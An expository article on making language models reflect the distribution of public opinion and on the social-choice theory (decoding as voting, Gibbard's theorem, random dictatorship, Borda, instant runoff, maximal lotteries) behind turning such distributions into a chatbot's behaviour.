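When they had to answer as members of the public, all three post-trained models did worse than a uniform guess, which scores 0.271, even at a raised temperature. The base models did about as well as a uniform guess on this measure and clearly better on the Wasserstein distance. Post-training generally helped when the task was to state percentages, and Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, got down to 0.142. Nobody outside the large labs can check whether the pattern for sampled answers holds for models that strong, because the labs don't release their base models.

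These comparisons can't show which part of post-training causes the narrowing. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) produced it deliberately by training models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, and found that the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to.

### Training on survey distributions

The most direct way to close the gap is to train on the surveys themselves. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, built a dataset called SubPOP for this purpose. Each training example consists of a question, a group of Americans and the shares of that group who gave each answer. The prompt describes the group, for instance people who live in the South, and lists the options. The model assigns a probability to each option's letter, and training adjusts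 the model to reduce

Σ P_people(y) × log(P_people(y) / P_model(y))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the people to the model, and it heavily penalizes a model that rarely or never gives an answer many people give. In the 23-person example, A contributes 0.97 bits to the sum when the model does A 5% of the time. If the model did A only 0.5% of the time, A would contribute 2.13 bits. The contribution would grow without limit as the model's share approached zero, so training on this divergence keeps a model from giving only the most popular answer.

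Suh and colleagues trained four base models on 3,229 questions and 22 groups, then tested them on OpinionQA, whose survey waves they had kept out of the training data. For the largest model, Llama-3-70B, the average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094 after training. Uniform guessing scored 0.178, and two samples of real people were 0.031 apart, so training closed about two fifths of the gap between the best prompt and the human samples. On questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, the distance fell from 0.160 to 0.096.

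The gains also extended to groups missing from the training data. No training example mentioned an age group, yet training a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, closed about 45% of the avoidable gap for age groups, compared with 47% for the groups in the training data. More data would help, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the dataset gave roughly three quarters of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would bring one of the models to 0.07.

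SubPOP teaches a model to predict shares. Arabi and colleagues tackle the other half of the problem, which is to get a model to sample from shares that somebody has given it. They use reinforcement learning, where the model answers the same prompt many times and each answer gets a reward. Rewarding the whole batch for matching the target doesn't work in the standard algorithm, because it judges each answer against the batch average, and if every answer gets the same reward there is nothing to learn from. Their solution is to give an answer y the reward

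2 × (target share of y − share of y among the other answers)

Suppose the batch of 100 answers contains 5 A's, 90 B's and 5 C's. If the target is the distribution of the 23 people's opinions, each A scores 2 × (0.348 − 4/99) = 0.62, each C scores 0.44 and each B scores −1.02. Training therefore makes A and C more common and B less common, and this effect weakens as the shares approach the target.

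After training, the model's probability of heads for the 0.5% coin fell from 68% to 4%. It also got better at sampling from opinion distributions. The problem isn't solved, because on types of distribution that were new to the model, the typical error was still 0.38 more than a perfect sampler's. The method also needs the shares in advance, and a developer who has them could use ordinary software to pick A, B or C at random and then prompt the model to do that one.

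### Combining models of communities

Other methods try to do without survey data. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) adds to a large general model a pool of smaller ones, each trained on text from a community, such as a culture or a political perspective. To estimate a distribution, the method has each community model write an opinion on the question, and the large model turns each opinion into probabilities for the options. The method then combines these probabilities across the communities, which *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) describes as aggregating distributions at the level of tokens. If the large model gives an option 70% with one community's opinion and 10% with another's, and the communities make up 60% and 40% of the population, the combined estimate is 46%.

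Anyone can add a community by plugging in another model, but the estimate can only be as good as the community models, and text that a community posts online may not represent its members. In tests by Suh and colleagues, Modular Pluralism cut the error rate in predicting the most popular answer from 73% to 56%, but its Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA was 0.285, much worse than the 0.178 of a uniform guess. They attribute this partly to the large model, which, like other instruction-trained models, tends to put most of its probability on one option. The method did better on GlobalOpinionQA, where it beat a plain prompt naming the country for three of the four models that Wu and colleagues tried.

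### Simulating demographic groups

Wu and colleagues' own method, Demographic Pluralism, replaces the community models with simulated people. It has three stages.

1. A language model picks the attributes that matter for the question. Age and gender are always included, and education, religion and ethnicity are optional. The method lists every combination and gives each a weight by multiplying published population shares. If women under 30 are 15% of a country, graduates 40% and members of some religion 10%, then young women graduates of that religion get 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.6%. A language model then removes combinations that seem implausible.
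2. For each remaining group, a language model invents a typical member and writes several different perspectives that people in the group might have on the question.
3. A model reads each perspective and gives probabilities for the survey's options. The method averages these within each group and then across groups.

Across four models, this gave Jensen–Shannon distances 8.4% to 26.4% lower than Modular Pluralism's. Much of the reduction came from having several perspectives per group. With Qwen2.5-7B, on the countries where the researchers could check individual survey responses, the distance was 0.21 with several perspectives and 0.31 with only one.

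Demographic Pluralism even beat training on survey data for three of the four models. The trained models learned from part of GlobalOpinionQA and then predicted answers to questions they hadn't seen. Their distances ranged from 0.217 to 0.539, compared with 0.270 to 0.292 for Demographic Pluralism. With Qwen2.5-7B, survey training produced much worse predictions than a plain prompt (0.539 against 0.394), which suggests that the success of survey training depends a good deal on the model.

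Wu and colleagues tried weighting the groups by population share, weighting them all equally, and giving small groups extra weight. Equal weights did best overall, though only slightly (0.268 against 0.275 with Qwen2.5-7B). A national distribution is the average of its groups' distributions weighted by population share, so equal weights can do better only if the estimates for the groups or the shares are wrong. The larger groups tended to have larger errors, so giving them less weight helped somewhat, but that is not a reason to give every group an equal say.

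The multiplication in the first stage also introduces error, because it assumes that attributes are unrelated. If members of the religion in the example are twice as likely as others to have a degree, the 0.6% figure is too low.

Simulated groups can also turn into caricatures. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured how far apart the answers of six groups were, such as Democrats and Republicans. Post-trained models playing members of these groups made the differences about twice as large as they are, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. Wu and colleagues were able to compare 79% of their simulated groups with real respondents. The average distance was 0.27 per group and 0.21 per country, so some of the errors cancel out in the national figure. They warn that the personas may still be stereotypes, and that the plausibility filter can remove real minorities.

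### How far the training carries over

A developer can't survey people about every prompt, so it matters whether a model trained on some questions also matches opinion on others. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested this with a very small model, Llama-3.2 1B Instruct. After training on 70% of OpinionQA, the model's average Wasserstein distance from human answers on unseen questions fell from 0.22 to 0.13.

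Part of that gain comes from spreading the answers out. Raising the temperature by the same amount for every question, with no training, reduced the distance to 0.17. Unlike training, however, temperature can't change which answer is most likely.

Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others. Results improved for nearly every combination. Training on politics or on COVID helped most with questions about trust in institutions. This fits what Suh and colleagues found for unseen groups, and it makes sense if people's opinions on different subjects are correlated and the model has already learned those correlations.

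Matching the distribution of opinion is easier on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones. Jo's second test used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer a question such as "name something people read" in their own words. Jo drew 100 answers from the model, grouped those with similar meanings and compared the groups with the 100 people's answers. After training, the average total variation distance on unseen questions was still 0.67, an improvement of only 7 percentage points. On about a fifth of the questions, none of the model's answers matched any of the people's.

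Training also had side effects. The model trained on OpinionQA got worse at a general knowledge test. The one trained on *Family Feud* got better at it, but left about a third of its short stories unfinished and told jokes without the punchline. Larger models may well be less affected. Arabi and colleagues, who also worked with a small model, found that training directly on the target probabilities harmed its general abilities, whereas their reinforcement learning method largely preserved them.

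Another of Jo's checks matters more for anyone who wants a chatbot to reflect public opinion. Jo asked the model eight ordinary questions 100 times each, including what it thought about the death penalty and universal healthcare. The answers of the model trained on OpinionQA were indistinguishable from those of the original. Training had moved its multiple-choice answers towards public opinion without changing what it said in conversation. Dierking and colleagues did find that multiple-choice training changed what models said in their own words, but their training pushed every answer the same way, which is a much cruder target than a set of proportions.

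They also propose a method that works on whole answers. The developer specifies how often each stance should appear, a second language model judges which stance each answer takes, and the model is trained to earn a high reward while keeping its stances close to the specified shares. The developer still needs a source for those shares. Sorensen and colleagues point out that no survey exists for most of what people ask chatbots. It also isn't obvious what questions such a survey should include. A pollster can find out how many people support basic income, but hardly how a population would have worded a three-paragraph reply about it.

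### What a good match can still get wrong

Surveys go out of date, so some of a model's apparent error may be real change in opinion. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025 with a survey from 2019, before the pandemic and the inflation that followed it. A model that matched that survey perfectly would reproduce the economic views of 2019, and its developer would need to keep paying for new surveys and training to keep it current.

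A faithful match also includes views that a developer would rather not spread. If 5% of a population thinks that some minority should lose the right to vote, a matched chatbot takes that position in one out of 20 conversations on the subject. Sorensen and colleagues raise this problem and suggest restricting the model to a range of reasonable answers. The remaining shares then have to be scaled up to total 100% (a view held by 38% becomes 40% of the answers), so the model matches only the part of the population whose answers somebody considered reasonable.

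### Uses that need no decision

Most of the people who build these models intend the matched distribution for uses other than governing how a chatbot treats its users, which is the use much of this criticism assumes. Suh and colleagues want to help pollsters, who could try out a questionnaire on a model, see which groups they need to sample more heavily, and test their analysis before paying for the full survey. They say the model does not replace human participants. Wu and colleagues likewise write that their method's outputs should not replace surveys or consultation with the communities affected.

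For these purposes, distributional pluralism is the right goal. A pollster wants to know if 5% of people hold an ugly view, and nobody has to decide what a chatbot should do about it. The pollster can also use whichever method of getting the distribution from the model is most accurate, even if the model states percentages that don't match how often it would give each answer itself. Mistakes do less harm too, because the real survey comes afterwards and will expose them.

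The defence is weaker when no real survey follows. Simulated polls are most tempting where real polls are scarce, but models tend to be least accurate about those places. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes earlier work in which models matched opinion best in the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland and worst in Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh.

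## How a distribution of answers becomes a decision

Suppose a developer has matched the 23 people's first choices exactly, so that the model's probabilities are 8/23 for A, 9/23 for B and 6/23 for C. When somebody asks the chatbot about basic income, a further step has to turn these probabilities into a single behaviour. That step is a voting rule, though engineers usually treat it as a technical setting.

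### From probabilities to behaviour

Decoding turns a model's distribution of answers into an output. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes it as choosing a second distribution, based on the model's own, from which the system then draws its output. Greedy decoding puts all the probability on the highest-scoring option, while sampling spreads it over several. Social choice theorists also study probability distributions over options. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) defines a probabilistic social choice function as a mapping from profiles of people's preferences to policies, which are distributions of this kind. A survey, a model matched to its answers and a decoding setting together form such a function, but it uses only people's first choices.

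If the model picks directly between A, B and C, some common ways of taking the last step give these results for the 23 people.

| Step added to the matched distribution | Result | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the likeliest behaviour | B every time | Plurality vote |
| Sample once | 35% A, 39% B, 26% C | Random draw of one person |
| Sample once at temperature 0.5 | 35% A, 45% B, 20% C | Lottery tilted towards larger groups |
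| Sample once with a top-p cut-off of 0.7 | 47% A, 53% B, no C | Lottery with an entry threshold |
| Sample afresh in each of many conversations | About 35%, 39% and 26% of conversations | Proportional shares |
| Show the percentages to an official, who chooses | Whatever the official prefers | Decision by the official |

A top-p cut-off keeps the most likely options until their combined probability reaches a threshold, then drops the rest. It works like the minimum vote share that some parliaments require before a party gets any seats. Here it drops C, leaving all six of its supporters unrepresented.

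*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) treats decoding as a decision problem and points out that taking the most likely answer is best only if every wrong answer is equally bad. In voting terms, the rule is not neutral, because it suits someone who wants to satisfy as many first choices as possible and doesn't care whether everyone else gets their second choice or their last. Someone who wanted to avoid last choices would pick C, which the fewest people put last, but no decoding setting could reveal this from first choices alone.

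Real chatbots produce text word by word, so greedy decoding can miss even the plurality winner. For example, every A answer might open with "Basic" and every C answer with "On", while half the B answers open with "Economists" and half with "There". "Basic" has a probability of 35% and neither of B's openings has more than 20%, so the system starts with "Basic" and ends up with A. B loses because its probability is split between two openings, the same problem the Chinese restaurant with two floors had.

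Researchers sometimes add a majority step for good reasons, but it produces a very different distribution. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), a model predicts several times how a person with a given profile would vote, and the majority prediction becomes that person's vote. If the model predicts "Democrat" 60% of the time, the majority of 101 predictions will be Democratic about 98% of the time. A district full of such voters would vote almost unanimously.

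When a person makes the final decision, the distribution is only advice. An official who reads that 39% want B and 26% want C can still pick C, and the 23 people have no way to object. Users can also select the answer they prefer by pressing a "regenerate" button. A user who wants A and asks up to three times has a 72% chance of getting it.

### Drawing one person at random

Random dictatorship means drawing one of the 23 ballots at random and doing whatever that person put first, so each person has a 1-in-23 chance of deciding. Each option is as likely to be chosen this way as when a matched model samples its behaviour.

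The equivalence holds only if the 23 people reported how they want the chatbot to behave, not what they think of basic income. The system must also sample at a temperature of 1, without a cut-off, and the sampled behaviour must take effect. Even then, a model that a developer trained once and never updates reproduces only one result of a random dictatorship, not the rule itself. If one supporter of B switched to C, the rule would raise C's chances by 1/23, but the model's probabilities would stay the same.

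*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) suggests that language models already resemble random dictatorships before any preference training. On this view, the voters are the people who wrote the training text, and each counts in proportion to how much they wrote, so someone who posts a thousand comments gets a thousand times the weight of someone who posts one. Most of them were writing about the world, with no thought of how a chatbot should behave.

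### Gibbard's theorem

Random dictatorship is attractive because nobody can gain by lying. Your ballot affects the outcome only if it is the one drawn, and in that case you want your true first choice on it.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed how hard it is to get this protection in any other way. The theorem covers rules that turn rankings into a lottery over a finite list of options. Voters rank all the options without ties, and the rule must work for any rankings they might submit. It concerns two properties:

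- A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever get a lottery with a higher expected value, by that voter's own lights, by submitting a false ranking. This must hold however strongly the voter feels about each option.
- A rule is ex post efficient if an option has no chance of winning whenever everyone ranks some other option above it.

With three or more options, only random dictatorships have both properties. Each voter's chance of being drawn must be fixed in advance, but the chances needn't be equal unless the rule must also be anonymous.

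Gibbard credits this result to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein and derives it from a broader one. Every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one voter or restricts the outcome to a fixed pair of options. One mixture of the pairwise kind draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Among the 23 people, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10 and C beats A by 15 to 8, so each option would win a third of the time. If all 23 instead ranked A first, B second and C third, the draw would still be B and C a third of the time, and B would then win even though everyone preferred A.

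Efficiency excludes every rule restricted to a fixed pair of options, because everyone might prefer some third option to both. The remaining rules depend on only one voter's preferences. Such a rule must select that voter's first choice, because it would select the same option if everyone else agreed with the voter, and any other option would then be inefficient.

All the automatic steps in the table above are ex post efficient, since an option that everyone ranks below another gets no first choices. Only plain sampling is a random dictatorship, so the theorem implies that under each of the other rules people can sometimes gain by lying about their first choice. In the 23-person example, greedy decoding picks B, which leads A by 9 to 8. Four people rank C first, A second and B last. If two of them name A as their first choice instead, A wins by 10 to 9 and they avoid their last choice.

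At a temperature of 0.5, misreporting still helps, but by less. If one of those four people values C at 1, A at 0.9 and B at 0, answering honestly gives them an expected value of 0.517, while claiming to prefer A gives 0.524. So an engineer who lowered the temperature to make a chatbot less erratic would give people a reason to misreport what they want.

Relaxing efficiency slightly lets a strategyproof rule depart only a little from random dictatorship. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) examines rules that give a small probability to options that everyone ranks below the same other option. If there are three options and this probability never exceeds 5%, a strategyproof rule must still work as a random dictatorship at least 85% of the time.

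Restricting the rankings that people can hold makes more difference. If the behaviours are ordered A, C, B, from taking a side to giving no verdict, and everyone likes behaviours less the further they are from their favourite, then nobody puts C last. Nineteen of the 23 people fit this pattern. If the other four moved C up to second place, choosing the median person's favourite would be strategyproof and would select C. *Probabilistic Fixed Ballot Rules and Hybrid Domains* (Chatterji, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes all the strategyproof lotteries for preferences like these and for some looser patterns. But a developer can't assume that people's preferences fit such a pattern, and the four exceptions here break it.

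The ban on ties also matters, because people are often indifferent between similar responses. The usual extension of random dictatorship puts people in a random order and lets each in turn narrow the list to their favourites among the remaining options. This is still strategyproof, but it can waste probability. In *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015) give an example with four people and four options in which two of the options share a sixth of the probability, and all four people would prefer that it went to the other two. They prove that with at least four people and four options, every extension that treats people equally and options equally allows this kind of waste, manipulation or both.

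### What a random first choice leaves out

Gibbard called the mixtures in the theorem "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". Their main defect is that they ignore second choices. If half a group wants one thing, half wants another and everyone would be quite happy with a third, a random dictatorship never chooses the third.

The approval ratings that Stray and colleagues collected show that this can happen with chatbots. If a coin toss decided whether a response argued the liberal or the conservative side, people on the liberal side would give it an average rating of 0.62 and people on the conservative side 0.61. Both sides gave balanced responses a higher average rating, but a draw between each side's favorite kind of response would never produce a balanced one.

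Another result in Gibbard's article shows that no lottery can fix this without a drawback. Suppose a rule must never choose a lottery when another would give everyone a higher expected value. With three or more options, the only strategyproof rules that meet this standard are plain dictatorships, in which the same person always decides. Brandt and colleagues found a similar limit for Condorcet winners, options that beat every other option in a majority vote between the two. With three options, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner more than a two-thirds chance. Maximal lotteries always choose a Condorcet winner when one exists, but they are open to manipulation.

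Picking a random person's first choice also ignores how strongly people feel. Nine people who barely prefer B count for more than eight who would stop using the chatbot if it chose B.

### One model that stands in for many dictators

A literal random dictatorship over language models would be awkward to run because the developer would need a separate model for each person. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, under a strong assumption, a single model can in a certain sense replace the separate ones.

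In this setting, a model repeatedly chooses between two responses. A fixed list of features describes each response, and α is the first response's list minus the second's. Each person's utility is assumed to be linear in these features. Person n has a weight for every feature, collected in a vector θₙ, and the gain to that person from getting the first response instead of the second is the sum of each difference times its weight, or α · θₙ. The features can be complicated, so linearity doesn't mean that twice as much of something is always twice as good. The model has its own weights, and it chooses the first response with the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for those weights.

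They then define the model's impact as

ψ = average over choices of α × (probability of choosing the first response − ½)

Person n's welfare, compared with a model that tosses a coin every time, is θₙ · ψ. So the vector ψ, which has one number per feature, is all we need to know about the model to work out how well it serves each person. The possible impacts form a convex shape, which means any average of them also lies within it. Every point inside the shape (though not on its edge) is the impact of some model.

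A random dictatorship picks a person at random and runs that person's ideal model, so its expected impact is the average of the ideal models' impacts. Because the set of possible impacts is convex, a single model can have that same impact and so give every person the same expected welfare as the lottery. If the average lies on the edge of the set, as it does when everyone agrees on everything, a single model can come arbitrarily close to it but can't reach it, because the formula never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

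A single model can give each person the same expected welfare as a random dictatorship and still answer prompts differently. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the responses to each differ in one feature, but by twice as much for the second prompt. If 60% of people like the feature and 40% dislike it, a random dictatorship chooses the response with more of it 60% of the time for both prompts. The single model that replaces it does so about 56% of the time for the first prompt and 62% for the second, so it no longer matches the population on either prompt, even though each person's expected welfare is unchanged.

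Linear utilities also allow more strategyproof rules than Gibbard's theorem does, because they exclude many of the preferences that the theorem allows. For example, a separate majority vote on each choice is strategyproof when utilities are linear. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that in RLHF, a model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons has the same effect as picking a random annotator for each choice and following that annotator's label. If annotators always pick the response they prefer and all label the same mix of prompts, this is a random dictatorship, which is strategyproof. If their labels are noisy and reflect how strongly they feel, they can gain by exaggerating. The result applies to a model that chooses with the fitted probabilities, and the hard optimisation that usually follows pushes the model towards the more popular response.

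### How much welfare the lottery loses

Random dictatorship can serve a group as a whole very badly. Suppose nine people prefer X to Y by one point each, and a tenth prefers Y to X by ten points. Compared with a coin toss, always choosing Y would raise the group's expected total by 0.5 points. A random dictatorship chooses X 90% of the time, which lowers the expected total by 0.4 points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable welfare and what the method delivers, has no upper limit. This holds whatever chances the rule gives each person, as long as people can disagree along at least two dimensions and more than one person's welfare counts.

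To see what happens in practice, they estimated individual preferences from four sets of human choices. The language-model responses come from Zhang and colleagues' dataset, which has 2,387 annotators and 15 features. The food data come from 19 people with a stake in a charity that redistributes surplus food.

| What people chose between | Average gap between majority and minority | Welfare lost under random dictatorship |
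|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Responses from language models | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Recipients of donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Victims in trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% |

A gap of 66 points means a typical split of 83% to 17%. The losses are measured against the highest total welfare any model could achieve, and they grow as people disagree more. None of the four comes near the worst case, because these datasets don't contain a small group with intense preferences opposed to a majority with weak ones. On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about which features counted in someone's favour but differed over how much each one counted.

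The figures depend on how well the estimated weights describe people. The weights predicted 88% of the choices that the researchers had held back for kidneys, but only 60% for trolley problems. Their average log loss on trolley problems, a score that penalizes confident mistakes, was 1.0, which is worse than the 0.69 from always guessing 50–50. The 41.8% is therefore shaky. The researchers also infer strength of feeling from how consistently a person chose, so someone who chose more consistently counts as caring more. "Welfare" here means how well the decisions match the respondents' preferences and doesn't include the patients' own welfare.

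The random dictatorship, ordinary RLHF and the model that maximises total welfare each left some of the annotators who compared language-model responses worse off than a coin toss would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose to prevent this by maximising total welfare subject to a minimum for each person. The minimum could be what the person would get from a coin toss or from the random dictatorship, or the highest level that everyone can reach at once. It could also be set a little below the coin-toss level, so that nobody loses more than a fixed fraction of the most they could have gained. The solution is mathematically the same as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below their minimum.

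On a single choice between X and Y, only a coin toss guarantees that nobody does worse than with a coin toss. With many choices, other rules can meet this requirement, because someone who loses on one prompt can gain on another. In the language-model data, the minimums removed the harm but lowered average welfare, mostly because of a small number of people with unusual preferences. These rules use the reported strength of people's preferences, so they lose the random dictatorship's protection against exaggeration. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the rules also concentrate power in whoever sets the minimums, and they leave open who that should be.

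### Answers that have to fit together

So far each question has stood on its own. Now suppose people ask a chatbot whether a basic income would be affordable (P), whether it would reduce poverty (Q), and whether it would do both. The reference population consists of three equal groups:

| Group | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |

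Each group's answers are consistent. A matched model answers yes to P two thirds of the time, yes to Q two thirds of the time and yes to "P and Q" one third of the time. Sampling each answer separately is equivalent to picking a group at random for each question, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely cases. In eight of them, the model answers yes to P and yes to Q but no to "P and Q". In another five, it answers yes to "P and Q" but no to at least one of P and Q. The answers are therefore inconsistent in 13 of the 27 cases, or 48%.

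Majority voting does worse, because two groups out of three accept P, two accept Q and two reject "P and Q". A chatbot that always gave the most common answer would therefore contradict itself every time. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can handle every consistent set of individual judgments, treat all people alike, decide every proposition by the same rule from people's judgments on that proposition alone, and always return a complete and consistent set of answers.

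Drawing one group and using its answers to all three questions solves the problem. The answers are consistent because that group's own answers are consistent, and over many draws each answer still comes up as often as it should. List and Pettit's theorem doesn't rule this out, because people are treated equally only before the draw, and afterward only the drawn group's judgments count.

A language model that had learned how people's answers go together could stay consistent within a conversation by sampling each answer in light of its previous ones. For example, after saying yes to P, it would say yes to Q half the time, and after saying yes to both, it would always accept "P and Q". This gives the same result as drawing one person at the start and answering as they would. But a developer who matches the percentages for each question separately doesn't teach the model how answers go together,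 and the model normally starts afresh in the next conversation. The developer could draw one perspective per user and keep it across conversations, though that user would then never hear another.

Wojtowicz and colleagues consider it more natural to draw a new person for each choice, and they show that everyone's expected welfare is the same as with a single draw. This holds in their framework because it adds up welfare one choice at a time, so a contradiction between two answers does not reduce the total.

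### When a lottery is fair

Gibbard was thinking of a community that has to make one choice, but a chatbot handles the same question many times, which weakens the case against choosing at random. In a thousand conversations about basic income, the model would do A about 348 times, give or take 30, so each group gets roughly its share. The stakes are also low, since a user who gets a one-sided answer can ask for the other side.

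This is fairness between groups with different preferences, not between users. Two users who ask about basic income would get different behaviours 66% of the time, and few would mind. But if the system were deciding claims for disability benefit, two people with identical claims could get opposite results, and having the right percentages overall would be a poor justification to the person who was refused.

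People also need a way to tell whether the draw was honest. Walsh (2023), in *Mechanisms that Play a Game, not Toss a Coin*, points out that a voter who loses to a randomly chosen dictator can do little but trust whoever ran the draw. A single draw gives almost no evidence that the lottery was fair, and checking a repeated lottery takes many draws (about 1,500 to estimate B's share to within 2.5 percentage points). Walsh worked on a new organ-matching system after doctors in Germany falsified records to move patients up the waiting list and donations fell by around 30%. The system had to be deterministic so that auditors could check it.

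Computers make the problem a little worse. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a language model's draws normally come from a pseudo-random number generator, and that anyone who controls its stream of numbers can reproduce them. This helps auditors, but it would also let a developer privately try different streams until one gave the desired result.

Walsh's remedy has the voters supply the randomness. Each of the 23 people submits a number from 0 to 22 along with their first choice. The organiser adds up the numbers and divides by 23, and the remainder determines whose first choice wins. If even one person picks a number at random, everyone has an equal chance of being selected, whatever the others do. Somebody who saw all the other numbers first could pick the one that made their own first choice win, so people would have to commit to their numbers in secret.

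Sampling an answer in proportion to how many people hold it is a bad way to make some decisions. Suppose a company lets an AI agent decide whether to permanently delete an archive, and 1% of the people it consulted would delete it. If the agent samples one answer, the archive has a 1% chance of being lost. If it samples a new answer every day, the chance of losing the archive rises to 63% after 100 days and 97% after a year. Repeated sampling gives each view its share when the subject is basic income, but here a single draw for deletion destroys the archive, however many earlier draws were for keeping it.

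## Choosing a rule that picks one answer

Sampling gives each view its share over many conversations, but a company deciding whether to delete an archive needs a single answer. A developer may also want a single answer on basic income, so that every user gets the same behaviour. Choosing the option with the most first-place votes would settle the question but ignore the rest of each ballot. Other rules use the full rankings in different ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* notes that it is easy to find cases where they elect different winners. The 23 people's rankings are an extreme case, because each of the three options wins under some well-known rule.

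### Three winners from the same ballots

As before, A takes a side, B leaves the conclusion to the user, and C gives a balanced account with a verdict. From best to worst, four of the 23 people rank the options A > B > C, four rank them A > C > B, nine rank them B > C > A, four rank them C > A > B, and two rank them C > B > A.

The Borda count gives an option two points for every first place and one for every second place. A gets 8 × 2 + 4 = 20 points, B gets 9 × 2 + 6 = 24, and C gets 6 × 2 + 13 = 25. C wins, even though it has the fewest first choices, because 13 people put it second.

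Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first choices, passes its ballots to their next choice, and repeats this until an option has a majority. Here it removes C first. Four of C's six supporters prefer A to B and the other two prefer B, so A wins by 12 to 11, although 11 of the 23 people rank A last.

Another approach is to compare the options in pairs. Majorities of the 23 people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This majority cycle leaves no Condorcet winner, so whichever option the developer picks, a majority would have preferred a particular other one. Each person's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined.

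Ranked pairs resolves a cycle by going through the pairwise results from the largest margin to the smallest and accepting each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The margins here are 7 for C over A, 3 for B over C and 1 for A over B. The rule accepts the first two and discards the last, so the ranking is B, C, A and B wins. Copeland's rule ignores the margins and scores each option by its pairwise wins minus its losses. Each option has one win and one loss, so all three tie.

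A maximal lottery doesn't break the cycle at all. For the 23 people it gives A a probability of 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11. To check that nothing beats it, draw an option from the lottery, compare it with a fixed option, and average the majority margins:

- Against A: 7/11 × (−1) + 1/11 × 7 = 0
- Against B: 3/11 × 1 + 1/11 × (−3) = 0
- Against C: 3/11 × (−7) + 7/11 × 3 = 0

No option, and therefore no mixture of options, has a positive expected margin against this lottery. Other lotteries fail this test. If the model gave each option a third of the time, for example, C would beat that policy by an average of (7 − 3)/3 = 1.33 votes. This works like rock, paper, scissors with unequal stakes. B does well because the only option that beats it, A, loses heavily to C. C's share is 9%, compared with 26% when the system draws a random person's first choice. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the lottery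 itself records the unresolved disagreement in a cycle.

### What the axioms require

Copeland's three-way tie shows that even mild axioms can conflict. If a chairperson breaks the tie, their ballot counts for more than anyone else's, which violates anonymity, the requirement to treat all voters alike. If the tie is broken alphabetically, A wins because of its name, which violates neutrality, the requirement to treat all options alike. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, notes that even with just two voters and two options, no rule can satisfy both requirements and always name a single winner. When the two voters disagree, something other than their ballots has to decide the winner.

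Unanimity requires a rule to pick an option that everyone ranks first. Pareto efficiency is stronger, because it also forbids the rule from picking an option if everyone prefers some other one. A developer could violate it through ordinary product testing. Let D be a long-winded version of B that all 23 people rank just below B. The chatbot starts with B. The developer tests A against B, finds that a majority prefers A, and switches. In later tests, a majority prefers C to A, and then 13 of the 23 prefer D to C, so the developer switches each time. The chatbot now does D, although all 23 people would rather have kept B. Efficiency is still a weak requirement. Bachmann and colleagues point out that an outcome can be efficient when it is ideal for one person and terrible for everyone else.

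Under the majority criterion, an option wins if more than half of the voters put it first. The Borda count violates this. If 12 of the 23 people ranked the options B, C, A and the other 11 ranked them C, A, B, then C would get 34 points and B only 24. It is debatable whether that is a defect, since C would be everyone's first or second choice and B would be the last choice of 11 people. Bachmann and colleagues adapt the criterion to AI systems by saying that a system should not produce an outcome if a majority prefers another that it could have produced. No system can satisfy this for the 23 people's actual rankings, which form a cycle, because whichever of A, B and C it produces, a majority prefers another. The criterion is more useful as a measure of how often a system goes against a majority, which they also propose.

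A rule is monotonic if moving the winner up on somebody's ballot, with everything else unchanged, never makes it lose. Instant runoff fails this test. In an example based on Grossi's, 10 people rank the options C, A, B, eight rank them A, B, C and seven rank them B, C, A. Instant runoff eliminates B first, and C then beats A by 17 to 8. But if two of the A, B, C voters move C to the top of their ballots, C loses, because A is now eliminated first, its remaining six ballots pass to B, and B beats C by 13 to 12.

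A rule satisfies participation if nobody gets a worse result by voting than by staying at home. Instant runoff fails this test too, as the original example with 23 people shows. If four of the nine people who rank the options B, C, A don't vote, B has only five first choices and is eliminated first. Its ballots pass to C, which beats A by 11 to 8. If those four do vote, A wins, so they get their last choice instead of their second. Bachmann and colleagues consider participation a basic guarantee for AI systems, but not a trivial one, because a system can use what people report to pursue its own objective. For example, a shopping assistant might learn that a customer hates haggling and stop looking for discounts.

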